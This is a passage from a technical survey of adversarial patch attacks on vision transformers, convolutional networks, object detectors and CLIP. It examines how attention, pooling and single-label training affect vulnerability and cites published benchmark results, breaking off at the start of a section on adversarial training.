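where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the update of token $i$. The score $Z_{ij}$ is a scaled dot product of two vectors, a query computed from token $i$ and a key computed from token $j$. The formula leaves out a learned transformation of the tokens and the shortcuts, which carry each token's previous content forward.

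### How one token captures attention

The weights in this average sum to one, as they do in global average pooling, but they depend on the image. If all the scores are equal, each of the 197 tokens has a weight of about 0.5%. If the patch's token scores 5.3 higher than every other token, its weight is 50%, and a lead of 9.9 raises it to 99%.

ResNet-50 averages the 49 locations in its last feature map, giving each a weight of 1/49 whatever the patch contains, so a patch can outweigh the scene only by producing feature vectors with large magnitudes or by affecting many locations. In a transformer, a patch can also reduce the scene's weight by drawing attention away from it. But capturing attention in one layer does not erase the information already in the other tokens, because residual connections carry it forward.

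This works only if one key matches many queries at once. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, found that the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. Moving a single key towards the query cluster therefore raises its score with nearly all the queries. Large learned weights make this easier by amplifying small changes in the token. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the largest amplification factor of the combined query and key weights rose from 0.8 before training to 61 after.

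Ordinary patch attacks tend to fail to exploit this weakness because when one attention score is far above the rest, small changes to it barely alter the softmax weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the tokens being averaged. Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term that rewards high pre-softmax scores between the patch's key and the queries.

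They also tested whether attracting attention is enough by itself to cause errors, using DETR, an object detector in which a transformer processes a convolutional network's feature map. They optimised a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image to attract attention in the first transformer layer, and the objective did not include the detector's output. Average precision, a measure of detection quality, fell from 54.4 to 2.1 in one version of DETR and from 53.0 to 29.5 in another, not counting detections that lay mostly under the patch. Redirecting attention can therefore be enough to cause widespread errors, but the damage varies a good deal between networks.

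### A comparison with matched training

Gu and colleagues made the most careful comparison between the two families. They trained ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) and DeiT-small, a vision transformer with 22 million, on ImageNet with the same recipe. On unaltered images, ResNet-50 reached 78.8% accuracy and DeiT-small 79.9%. They then took photographs that both networks had classified correctly, divided each into 196 squares, altered some of the squares, and counted how often the predicted label became wrong. In some tests they applied 15 types of natural corruption, such as noise, at their highest severity. In others they used Karmon and colleagues' adversarial attack, with 10,000 steps per image.

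| Altered squares | ResNet-50 fooled | DeiT-small fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196, natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer was better than the convolutional network at ignoring accidental damage but much easier to fool on purpose. A smaller pair, ResNet-18 and DeiT-tiny, showed the same pattern. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which gives little weight to a corrupted square but can be redirected by an attacker. The low weight given to corrupted squares may also help explain why PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the photograph, certified more images with a vision transformer than with a ResNet-50.

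DeiT's extra vulnerability probably comes from letting every square of the image attend to every other one. Cutting the image into squares does not explain it, because Mixer uses the same kind of squares but combines them without attention, and a single square fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was also about as hard to fool as the convolutional networks. LeViT, which combines convolution and attention, fell between the convolutional networks and DeiT.

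Gu and colleagues also repeated Karmon and colleagues' test of whether gradients concentrate on the patch. The adversarial square covered 0.51% of the image. It accounted for 0.55% of the total gradient for the wrong class in ResNet-50, barely more than its share of the area, and 2.21% in DeiT-small. The finding that a patch is not especially sensitive to small changes is therefore partly specific to convolutional networks.

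### Position and the token grid

A patch's position matters more in a ResNet than in these transformers. Gu and colleagues found that adversarial squares fooled ResNet-18 most often near the centre of the image, even when the main object was in a corner. On DeiT-tiny, the squares worked about equally well everywhere, even when the object was in the centre. They conclude that the architecture, rather than the object's position, causes these patterns. The ResNet-18 result agrees with the earlier estimate that a central patch controls more of ResNet-50's last feature map than a corner patch does.

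Lovisotto and colleagues found the same difference with a 16 by 16 pixel patch, which covers 0.5% of the image. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture but different training, and DeiT-T is a smaller version of DeiT-B.

| Network | No patch | Ordinary attack, corner | Ordinary attack, centre | Attention-Fool, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
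| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | 31.1% | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Lovisotto and colleagues gave the ordinary attack a better optimiser, and this improved attack caused most of ViT-B's loss of accuracy. Without the improvement, ViT-B's accuracy in the corner test was 13.5%. Weak attacks may therefore explain some of the robustness that transformers appeared to have in earlier work.

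The first patches for transformers had to line up with the grid of squares. Gu and colleagues' patch fooled DeiT-small 61.5% of the time in its original position, but only 0.3% of the time when they moved the finished patch by one pixel. When they moved it by 16 pixels, so that it exactly covered the neighbouring square, it succeeded 8.4% of the time. A patch optimised at a random position, without regard to the grid, succeeded 47.9% of the time.

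Later attacks have largely removed this limitation. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) trained a generator to make patches that need no alignment. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these patches succeeded on up to 97.1% of images with ViT-B/16, the version of ViT-B with 16-pixel squares.

### When the ranking reverses

Whether a transformer is weaker than a convolutional network can depend on how much an attack may change each pixel. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) altered the square that received the most attention in a transformer, or the most salient square in a ResNet. With no limit on the pixel values, DeiT-S (the same design as DeiT-small) kept 6.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. When no pixel value could change by more than 8 out of 255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%.

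Which network was more accurate also depended on the number of altered pixels. When Fu and colleagues changed about 25 of the 256 pixels in one square, DeiT-S was more accurate than ResNet-50 (69.0% versus 57.0%). When they changed about 200, ResNet-50 was more accurate (26.5% versus 16.6%). Earlier studies had found transformers more robust to faint changes across the whole image. In an adversarial patch, by contrast, every pixel in a small area can take any value.

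The gap also narrowed for larger networks. When both attacks used only the ordinary classification loss, DeiT-B kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-152 kept 22.6%. Adding an attention term to the loss reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.0%.

### Very large filters

Convolutional networks with very large filters also let distant regions interact early in the network. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared RepLKNet, whose filters are up to 31 by 31, with transformers and ordinary convolutional networks. When squares containing half of the information about the main object were blacked out, RepLKNet lost 25.1 points of accuracy and ViT-B lost 44.4. A version of RepLKNet with 3 by 3 filters lost 61.8 points, so RepLKNet's robustness to this occlusion came mostly from its large filters. RepLKNet also did better than ViT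 and ResNet-50 against attacks that change the whole image.

They did not test adversarial patches, and their other results do not reliably predict how the networks would respond to them. DeiT also tolerates damaged squares and faint whole-image changes better than a ResNet, yet it is easier to fool with a patch. Wider filters should help a patch affect more locations, but they may also help the network use the rest of the scene. Kimhi and colleagues plan to add ConvNeXt and vision transformers to their benchmark of patch positions, which would give a more direct comparison.

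### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that patches can fool both convolutional networks and transformers, but gives less evidence about which are weaker. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attacked an undefended vision transformer in the same way as their ResNet-50 and VGG-19. A patch of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced cut the transformer's accuracy from 83.85% to 0.0%, and a LaVAN patch cut it from 82.4% to 5.8%. All three networks ended too close to zero to be ranked. ResNet-50's accuracy under the LaVAN patch varied from 3.25% to 8.6% across the computers they used, a wider range than its difference from the transformer.

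Kazoom and colleagues trained a generator to make targeted patches and tested them at several positions. Patches of 64 by 64 pixels (8.2% of the image), placed at the peak of a Grad-CAM map, produced the target class on 99.98% of images with ResNet-50 and 99.99% with ViT-B/16. With 32-pixel patches at random positions, the rates fell to 5.0% and 2.7%. Results between these two extremes were erratic. A 32-pixel patch in the centre succeeded 96.7% of the time on ViT-B/16 but 4.8% on ResNet-50, even though ResNets are usually most vulnerable at the centre. The generator may have trained poorly in some settings.

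Patches made for other networks can give the opposite ranking. Kumar and Agarwal found that the patches of Pintor and colleagues lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy only from 85.1% to 82.7% and produced the attacker's chosen label 0.7% of the time. ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy to the same patches. They were made using convolutional networks and may exploit features that transformers do not share. However, *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made against convolutional object detectors also misled transformer classifiers.

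Kumar and Agarwal's result also suggests that obstruction explains little of ResNet-50's loss, since the same squares hid the same parts of the photographs from both networks. The comparison isn't conclusive, because transformers cope better with missing parts of an image.

### Differences in size, data and training

In most of these comparisons, the networks differ in more than architecture. ViT-B has about 86 million parameters, more than three times as many as ResNet-50, and developers often pretrain it on a dataset larger than the 1,000-class ImageNet. DeiT is trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, but its training images are heavily altered. Fu and colleagues used the published weights of each network, so their DeiTs and ResNets also differed in training.

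In Lovisotto and colleagues' table, DeiT-B kept 13.1% accuracy under Attention-Fool and ViT-B kept 0.1%, although the two models have the same architecture. The much smaller DeiT-T fell to zero, so size alone does not explain the transformers' weakness.

Normalisation can affect vulnerability to patches as much as the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer. Gu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that had almost the same clean accuracy. A patch fooled a version with standardised filter weights 51.3% of the time. Adding group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each image, raised the rate to 71.1%. This increase is about as large as the difference between ResNet-18 and DeiT-tiny in their ImageNet test. The result also doesn't support the idea that batch normalisation explains why convolutional networks are easy to attack.

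Their matched pairs therefore remain the best evidence that attention itself adds a weakness. The recent studies have not repeated that comparison with small patches and matched training, so they neither confirm nor overturn the 2021 and 2022 ranking for current networks.

### What is specific to convolution and pooling

A small region can dominate a prediction without convolution or global average pooling. This happens in the vision transformers above, which predict the label from a class token, and in VGG16, which uses convolution but no final average. Each network combines evidence from many regions, and one region can contribute far more than its share.

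The architectures differ in how a region gains that influence. ResNet-50's final average gives each location a fixed weight but does not limit the length of its feature vector, so a region can gain influence through a long vector. Lovisotto and colleagues note that ViT normalises tokens before they enter attention, which limits the advantage of a long vector. However, a token's weight can rise from 0.5% to nearly 100%. The need for long feature vectors, the gradual spread from the patch and the advantage of a central position are therefore features of convolutional networks with pooling, not general requirements for a patch attack.

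A defence has to limit whichever quantity the attacker can raise. In ResNet-50, feature norm clipping limits the length of the feature vectors. For transformers, Gu and colleagues divided the attention scores by a temperature above 1 before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, a score lead that would have given the patch 99% of the weight gives it about 42%. Dividing the scores made DeiT harder to fool and rarely reduced its clean accuracy. It barely helped Swin, whose local windows already restrict what one patch can influence. Gu and colleagues tested the change only with the ordinary attack, so an attack that targets the attention scores directly might succeed more often.

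## Does training on one label per image invite the failure?

The networks compared so far combine regions in different ways, but almost all of them learned from ImageNet, where each photograph has one correct label. A weakness that VGG16, ResNet-50 and vision transformers share could therefore come from the labels instead of the architecture. Brown and colleagues conjecture that because only one class counts as correct, however many things a photograph shows, the network learns to find the most "salient" item, and a patch dominates the prediction by being more salient than any real object.

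The strongest form of the conjecture concerns both the network's output and its training. A single-label classifier can report only one class, so a patch recognised as a toaster displaces the banana even if the network has recognised both. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, give this as part of the reason the toaster sticker works. Training could make this worse because it penalises any score the network gives to a second object, even one that is present in the image.

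If only the answer format matters, the banana's score stays high despite the patch, and the banana is still one of the two highest-scoring classes. If training matters too, the network should have learned to lower the banana's score whenever something more prominent is in view.

### What the loss does to a second object

Classifiers usually train by minimising the cross-entropy between their probabilities $p_c$ and the label, written as $y_c = 1$ for the labelled class and 0 for all others:

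$$L = -\sum_c y_c \log p_c \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c$$

Training moves each logit against this gradient, raising the labelled class's logit and lowering every other class's in proportion to the probability the network currently gives that class. Suppose a photograph shows a banana and a toaster, the label is "banana", and the network gives both classes a logit of 4 and all others much lower logits. The banana and the toaster then each have a probability of about one half. Training raises the banana's logit with a strength of 0.5 and lowers the toaster's with the same strength. It lowers the logit for "volcano", which isn't in the picture and has a logit of −4, with a strength of only 0.0002. So training most strongly suppresses the class of the second object, which the network has correctly recognised.

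The usual alternative treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns each logit into its own probability, and the gradient becomes $\sigma(z_c) - y_c$. For the same photograph and the same logits, the pushes are:

| Loss | Label | Push on banana | Push on toaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Banana only | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Softmax | Half banana, half toaster | 0 | 0 |
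| Yes or no | Banana only | +0.02 | −0.98 |
| Yes or no | Banana and toaster | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The third row shows that changing the loss is not enough. If the label still omits the toaster, the yes-or-no loss suppresses the toaster's score about twice as hard as softmax does. *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations* (2022) reports this effect in practice. Networks trained on one label per image, with every unlabelled class counted as absent, were biased towards predicting a single class.

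The losses also differ in whether, after training, raising one label's logit lowers another label's probability. If a patch raises the toaster's logit from 4 to 10 and leaves the banana's at 4, softmax cuts the banana's probability from 50% to 0.25%. The banana's yes-or-no probability stays at 98%.

This derivation covers only a single photograph, so it supports the conjecture less than it seems to. In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) work out what happens when similar scenes recur with different labels. If half of the photographs that show both objects are labelled "banana" and half "toaster", the pushes cancel when the network gives each class a probability of one half. Cross-entropy therefore trains the network to reproduce how often each label occurs with such a scene. The network learns to choose one object confidently only if the labels consistently favour that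 object. Yun and colleagues note that networks trained on single labels tend to spread their probability over several classes when a photograph shows objects from several classes.

The suppression is also limited to classes that appear together. In ResNet-50's last layer, one training step changes the weights of class $c$ by

$$\Delta w_c = \eta\,(y_c - p_c)\,g$$

where $g$ is the pooled feature vector and $\eta$ the step size. When the label is "toaster" and the network also sees a banana, this step reduces the banana's weights on every active feature, including the toaster's features. Over many such photographs, toaster features could come to count against bananas, which is what an attacker would want. But few photographs show both. A universal toaster patch overrides classes that probably never share a photograph with a toaster, so suppression learned from shared photographs can explain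 only part of its success.

A network could also learn to count toaster features against bananas because photographs of toasters rarely contain bananas. This would happen even if every object in each training image were labeled.

### Crops that carry the whole photograph's label

Standard training makes the labels less accurate by cropping the photographs at random. At each step, the software cuts out a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to the network's input size. The crop keeps the label of the whole photograph. Yun and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. If a crop contains only the barn, training on it raises the score for "ox" and lowers the score for "barn".

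One study drew 100 crops from each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and compared them with boxes drawn around the labelled objects. About 8% of the crops missed the object entirely. Only 23.5% overlapped the box well, meaning that the area they shared was more than half of the total area the two covered. The second figure exaggerates the problem, because a small crop from the middle of a large object fails this test even though it shows only the object.

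Cropping can train the network to label a photograph from as little as 8% of its pixels, but the software enlarges the crop first. The smallest crop is equivalent to a square about 63 pixels wide in a 224-pixel photograph. Stretching makes it about 3.5 times as wide, so its content fills the entire feature map. The network therefore learns to recognise objects from their parts, which may help a patch that imitates an eye or a wheel. It gets no practice in letting a small region outweigh a visible banana, because the crop removes the rest of the scene.

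### How many photographs show more than one class?

The conjecture depends on photographs that contain a second, unlabelled object. Several groups have counted these in ImageNet's validation set, and their counts range from about one in seven images to one in three.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected candidate labels from a set of image classifiers. They kept the original label when all the classifiers' labels matched it. They sent each of the other 24,889 photographs to five annotators, who judged whether each of up to eight candidate labels was present. About 29% of the re-annotated photographs either showed several objects or belonged to a class with synonyms, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". These made up roughly 15% of all the photographs with a label in the new set.

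In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to choose one label for each distinct object, which excludes synonyms. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators and had them draw a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that a viewer would notice immediately.

| Audit | Photographs covered | Share with more than one label |
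|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000, about half judged by people | about 15% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% |

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as an object. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original instructions, which asked for every visible object, however small. In one photograph of a computer mouse they list eight classes, including a sweatshirt and a window shade. They also judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong and found nothing from the 1,000 classes in 3.8% of the photographs.

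The share of images with several valid labels also depends on the dataset. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found several valid labels for about 16% of images in ImageNet's validation set, but about 48% in ImageNetV2, which other researchers later built to imitate it.

These audits all cover test photographs, but the conjecture is about training. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the findings carry over to the training set because ImageNet's creators collected both sets in the same way. Volkov and colleagues cite evidence that the two sets differ, and make no claim about the training set. If the rates are similar in both sets, one label fully describes between two thirds and 85% of training photographs, and the loss has no second object to suppress in them.

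### Does the label name the most prominent object?

ImageNet's creators typed the name of a class into search engines, collected the results, and asked annotators whether each photograph contained an object of that class. They told the annotators, who did not know what the other classes were, to ignore clutter. The label is therefore the search term, whatever else is in the picture. Brown and colleagues assumed instead that the correct label belongs to the most salient item.

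Tsipras and colleagues found that 650 of their 2,156 photographs with several objects were labeled with an object that most annotators did not consider the main one. That is 30% of the multi-object photographs and 6.5% of the full sample. On those 650, networks still predicted the official label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random.

One example from Tsipras and colleagues is the ImageNet class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. People looking at photographs with this label tend to name the military uniform, which is also an ImageNet class, but networks predict the helmet. They suggest that networks exploit a pattern in the dataset, where uniforms are common in photographs labelled "pickelhaube" but helmets are not common in those labelled "military uniform".

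Beyer and colleagues found the same kind of skill across classes. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that knew all the correct labels and chose one at random would match the official label 29.9% of the time. VGG16, the network that mistook the banana for a toaster, matched it 60.0% of the time, and the best networks 71.1%. But VGG16 did worse than random choice on three of the other four classes in their table, partly because it also predicts labels that are simply wrong.

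These results change the conjecture more than they refute it. Training on single labels does reward a network for choosing among the objects in a photograph, but the rewarded choice is the object that someone probably searched for, which is often the most distinctive one rather than the largest. This may make an attack even easier, because a network that labels a photograph "helmet" rather than "uniform" already lets a small, distinctive region decide the label. The comparison is limited, though, because the training images showed helmets with uniforms but not toaster stickers with bananas.

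When networks misclassify photographs with several objects, they usually predict the label of another object in the picture. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was more than 10 points lower on such photographs, but the gap almost disappeared when they counted the label of any object in the picture as correct. The scores for the other objects must therefore be the highest fairly often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network has learned to suppress them.

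### Classifiers that can report several labels

A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so a patch that makes it report a toaster does not automatically stop it from reporting a banana. In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) point out that an attacker can aim to make the classifier report a class that is absent or miss one that is present.

The arithmetic of average pooling suggests how much protection this gives. Suppose the local logit is 5 for "banana" and −5 for "toaster" at all 49 locations, and a patch controls nine of them. It sets the toaster's local logit there to $Y$ and the banana's to $-X$. In a single-label classifier, the toaster wins if

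$$9Y - 40\cdot 5 > 40\cdot 5 - 9X, \quad\text{or}\quad X + Y > 44.4$$

In a single-label classifier, the attacker can change the prediction from banana to toaster with toaster evidence alone. In a multi-label classifier that reports every class with a positive logit, the same change requires toaster evidence $Y > 22.2$ and evidence against the banana $X > 22.2$. The total required is the same, and nothing in the pooling step prevents the patch from supplying both kinds of evidence. If the attacker only wants the toaster to appear among the labels, $Y > 22.2$ is enough, which makes the attack easier than in the single-label case.

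Jacob and colleagues built a defence that treats each class as a separate classifier and applies PatchCleanser's double masking to each one. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several labelled objects each, an undefended network had an average precision of 91.1% on clean images. The defended network had 85.3% on clean images and a guaranteed 44.9% under any single patch of the assumed size. On Pascal VOC, a similar collection with 20 classes, the corresponding figures were 96.1%, 92.6% and 56.0%.

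We can learn little from these guarantees about how easily a patch fools an undefended multi-label network, because the gap between 85.3% and 44.9% could come from real weakness or from a conservative proof. Attacks that change every pixel slightly offer some indirect evidence. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2019) let the attacker choose some labels to change and others to keep, then searched for the smallest change to the image that achieved both. They report that such attacks are effective, so independent labels do not by themselves stop an attacker from changing selected labels in a network's answer. This doesn't show whether a patch can do the same, because a patch has to affect all the labels from one place.

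### The prediction about object detectors

Based on their conjecture, Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch to show up as a toaster in the output of an object detector or a segmentation network "and not to affect other portions of the image", because these networks can report many things at once.

In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted the original toaster patch into a photograph and ran Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes thousands of regions and classifies each. The detector still recognised every object. This fits the prediction about other portions of the image, but the test is weak because the published example is one photograph and Brown and colleagues had optimised the patch against classifiers. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors.

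Liu and colleagues then optimised a patch against the detector, treating the patch as the only object in the image, and the average precision of Faster R-CNN fell from 75.1 to about 1. But Lee and Kolter found that Liu and colleagues had not limited the patch's pixels to valid colours, so no real image could contain it. Lee and Kolter repeated the attack with valid colours on another detector, YOLOv3. The attack was much weaker, and YOLOv3 often detected the patch with high confidence alongside everything else.

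That is close to what Brown and colleagues had predicted, but Lee and Kolter trace it to the attacker's objective. YOLOv3 divides the image into a grid, and the cell that contains the patch dominates the loss in Liu and colleagues' version. Once the detector reports the patch, the optimiser gains little by suppressing anything else. Lee and Kolter instead maximised the detector's error on the real objects, so that every grid cell under a real object contributed. Their patch covered between 4% and 8% of the image and appeared at random positions:

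| Attack | Detector | Average precision without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, any pixel values | Faster R-CNN | 75.1 | 0.98 |
| Lee and Kolter, DPatch objective, valid colours | YOLOv3 | 55.4 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter, own objective, valid colours | YOLOv3 | 55.4 | 13.8 |
| Saha and colleagues, corner patch, valid colours | YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 |

The first three rows may overstate the damage to distant objects. Average precision also falls when a detector detects objects that aren't there, and a patch can cause many false detections at its own position.

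Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) removed this ambiguity in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They placed a patch covering just under 6% of the image in the top left corner, used only photographs in which no object of the chosen class touched the patch, and deleted any false detections on it before scoring. They attacked only the score for an object's class, not the score for whether an object is present. One universal patch per class still lowered average precision by about 20 points on photographs they had not used to make it. In a similar test with patches fitted to single images, white squares and random noise had no such effect.

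The prediction therefore does not hold for patches in general, although it may hold for a patch designed only to look like a toaster. YOLOv2 trains on photographs in which every object of its 20 classes has a box and a label, so ignoring the less prominent objects would lower its accuracy. Yet a patch in the corner of an image can change what YOLOv2 detects elsewhere in that image.

Saha and colleagues attribute this to context. Each of YOLOv2's outputs has a receptive field that spans the image, so the detector uses the surroundings to identify objects. They tried to shrink the field by replacing the filters in the later layers with 1 by 1 filters, but this made accuracy on clean images poor. It worked better to penalise the network during training whenever a detection depended on features outside its own box, which they measured with gradients. The penalty improved robustness more than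 the other defences they compared, without changing the labels.

A patch's effect depends on distance in a detector, as it does in a classifier. When Lee and Kolter printed their patch and held it in front of a webcam, it had less effect on objects further away and failed to hide those detected with the highest confidence.

Detectors are an imperfect test because many start from a network already trained on ImageNet's single labels and could inherit some of the weakness from it. In *Carpet-bombing patch*, for example, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) turn an ImageNet classifier called Darknet-19 into a YOLO detector by further training.

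### A patch that ignores the labels

Labarbarie and colleagues' own attack bears on the conjecture from another direction, because it makes no use of labels at all. They looked for the patch $\delta$ that maximises

$$\sum_{l,k} \big\| \big(f_l(x_\delta)_k - f_l(x)_k\big) \odot m_l \big\|_2$$

where $f_l(x)_k$ is channel $k$ of the feature map at layer $l$ and $x_\delta$ is the image with the patch. The mask $m_l$ is 0 over the patch and 1 everywhere else, so the optimiser gets credit only for disturbing features outside the patch's own area. It has no target class and no information about what the network is for.

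In the classification test, the patch was optimised to disturb only the last stage of ResNet-50 and was kept in the top left corner. Accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet photographs fell from 76.06% to 0.69%. The features changed mostly around the patch, which is consistent with the effective receptive field. Accuracy fell only from 70.14% to 62.99% on ResNet-18, which was not used in the optimisation, so covering part of the image explains little of the damage. Patches made in this way also harmed object detection on Pascal VOC and segmentation of street scenes.

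This attack caused wrong labels by disturbing the neighbouring features, without trying to produce a more salient toaster or any other object. However, the result concerns wrong labels in general, while the conjecture about the most salient item mainly explains how an attacker gets the model to predict a chosen label. The optimiser may also have found, by chance, features that strongly support a particular class.

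### Image-text models

Models such as CLIP learn from captioned photographs and have no fixed list of classes. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with written descriptions and picks the closest. A caption can mention both the banana and the notebook, so one might expect this training to avoid the problem.

But CLIP's training loss contains the same competition. As Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, write it, the loss for image $j$ in a batch is

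$$-\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x_j,\,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x_j,\,t_k)/\tau}}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how well an image matches a caption and $\tau$ is a learned scale. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. This is a softmax in which one caption is correct and every other caption in the batch is wrong, even if it also describes something in the photograph. CLIP therefore tests what happens without a fixed label list, but not what happens without a single correct answer. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that trains with a yes-or-no loss for each pair, would be a better test.

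Huang and colleagues found one pattern of faint changes that misleads many CLIP models, and larger systems built on them, across photographs and tasks. The pattern changes each pixel value by at most 12 on a scale of 0 to 255. They also formulate a patch version of the attack, but their main results concern the faint pattern. Those results show that the models are vulnerable, without showing whether a small region can dominate them.

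Written words are a more specific way for a small region to dominate a prediction. Volkov and colleagues identified 284 single-label photographs in which a viewer has to read visible text to identify the object. SigLIP2 was right on 96.5% of these, compared with 89.1% of all single-label photographs. EfficientNetV2, an ordinary classifier trained without captions, dropped from 88.8% to 82.0%. The text occupied part of the object and described it correctly. A sticker with the wrong word would supply the same kind of evidence for the wrong class, without any optimisation, but Volkov and colleagues did not test misleading text.

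### What happens when the labels improve

The most direct approach is to keep the network and change its labels or its loss. Beyer and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the same single labels with softmax and with a yes-or-no loss, but did not attack the resulting networks. After 270 passes over the data, accuracy on their corrected labels was 82.9% with softmax and 83.9% with the yes-or-no loss. Removing training photographs with suspect labels raised accuracy slightly further.

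Yun and colleagues went further and relabelled the training set. A stronger network, EfficientNet-L2, produced class scores for each region of every training photograph. For each random crop, they pooled the scores inside it and used the result as the label, so that a crop of the barn got a label that was mostly "barn". They then trained the same ResNet-50 on the old and the new labels:

| Test | Original labels | Multiple labels for each crop |
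|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| One-step attack on every pixel | 25.7% | 31.3% |
| Objects on misleading backgrounds | 25.9% | 34.6% |
| Natural corruptions such as noise | 27.9% | 28.1% |

The gain on misleading backgrounds is the most relevant to patches, because a patch beside a banana is in effect a very misleading piece of background. In that test, researchers replace the background with one chosen to mislead the network. Better labels seem to have made the network depend more on the object itself.

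This result doesn't support a conclusion about patches, for several reasons. The backgrounds are natural images, and nobody optimised their pixels against the network. The attack on every pixel took a single step, which is the weakest kind. Yun and colleagues also kept the softmax, so raising one class's probability still lowers the others. The new labels came from a stronger network trained on extra data, so some of the robustness may have come from imitating it. They measured the separate effects of multiple labels and local labels only on ordinary accuracy, where each added about half a percentage point.

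In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) give a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from training on more than one label per image. They treat each output of a network as a task and ask how much a tiny change to the image can raise the average loss over $M$ tasks. If the tasks' gradients are independent, they partly cancel, and this vulnerability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so with four tasks it is half as large as with one. If every pair of the four gradients has a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives 79% of the single-task vulnerability, and with perfect correlation there is no gain.

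Their experiments on street scenes and indoor scenes agreed with this, and training on extra tasks also helped somewhat when the attacker targeted only one task. However, the theory assumes changes so small that the network responds to them almost linearly, whereas a patch replaces pixels outright. The benefit is also largest when the attacker must change many outputs together, which the toaster sticker does not have to do.

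### An experiment on labels and patches

The evidence on labels and the evidence on patches come from different networks. A fair test would study both in the same networks, using four versions of ResNet-50 that cover each combination of loss (softmax or yes-or-no) and labels (the original single labels or complete ones). All four would be trained on the same photographs and crops for the same length of time. People would have to supply or check the complete labels, because labels from a stronger network would also pass on some of its other strengths.

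The researchers would then optimise universal toaster patches against each version separately, at several sizes, and paste them into photographs they had not used. A picture of a real toaster of the same size would serve as the control. Two measurements would separate the claims in Brown and colleagues' conjecture:

- How large must the patch be before "toaster" gets the highest score? All four versions can answer this, whatever their loss, and pooling and receptive fields alone predict similar sizes.
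- When "toaster" wins, is "banana" still in second place? If so, the patch exploited the rule that a classifier may give only one answer. If the banana drops below classes that aren't in the picture, the patch has damaged the evidence for it.

If single-label training causes the failure, the banana should keep second place much more often in the version trained with complete labels and a yes-or-no loss. If the banana drops just as far in every version, the cause is how the network combines its regions. The control checks whether the network trained with complete labels can report both a banana and a real toaster, as it should. If it can't, it hasn't learned what the test requires.

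A smaller experiment would need no new training. Yun and colleagues released the weights of a ResNet-50 trained on their relabelled images, so anyone could run the same attack on it and on an ordinary ResNet-50. A difference between the two could still come from the stronger network that produced the new labels.

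## What training against patches changes

Putting patches into the training images is a more direct way to make a network resist them than changing the labels. In patch adversarial training, an optimiser keeps making new patches against the network while it learns, and the network trains to give each patched image its true label. The architecture and the labels stay the same, so the results show how much this training can reduce an ordinary convolutional network's vulnerability to patches.

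### The objective and the training loop

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the goal as

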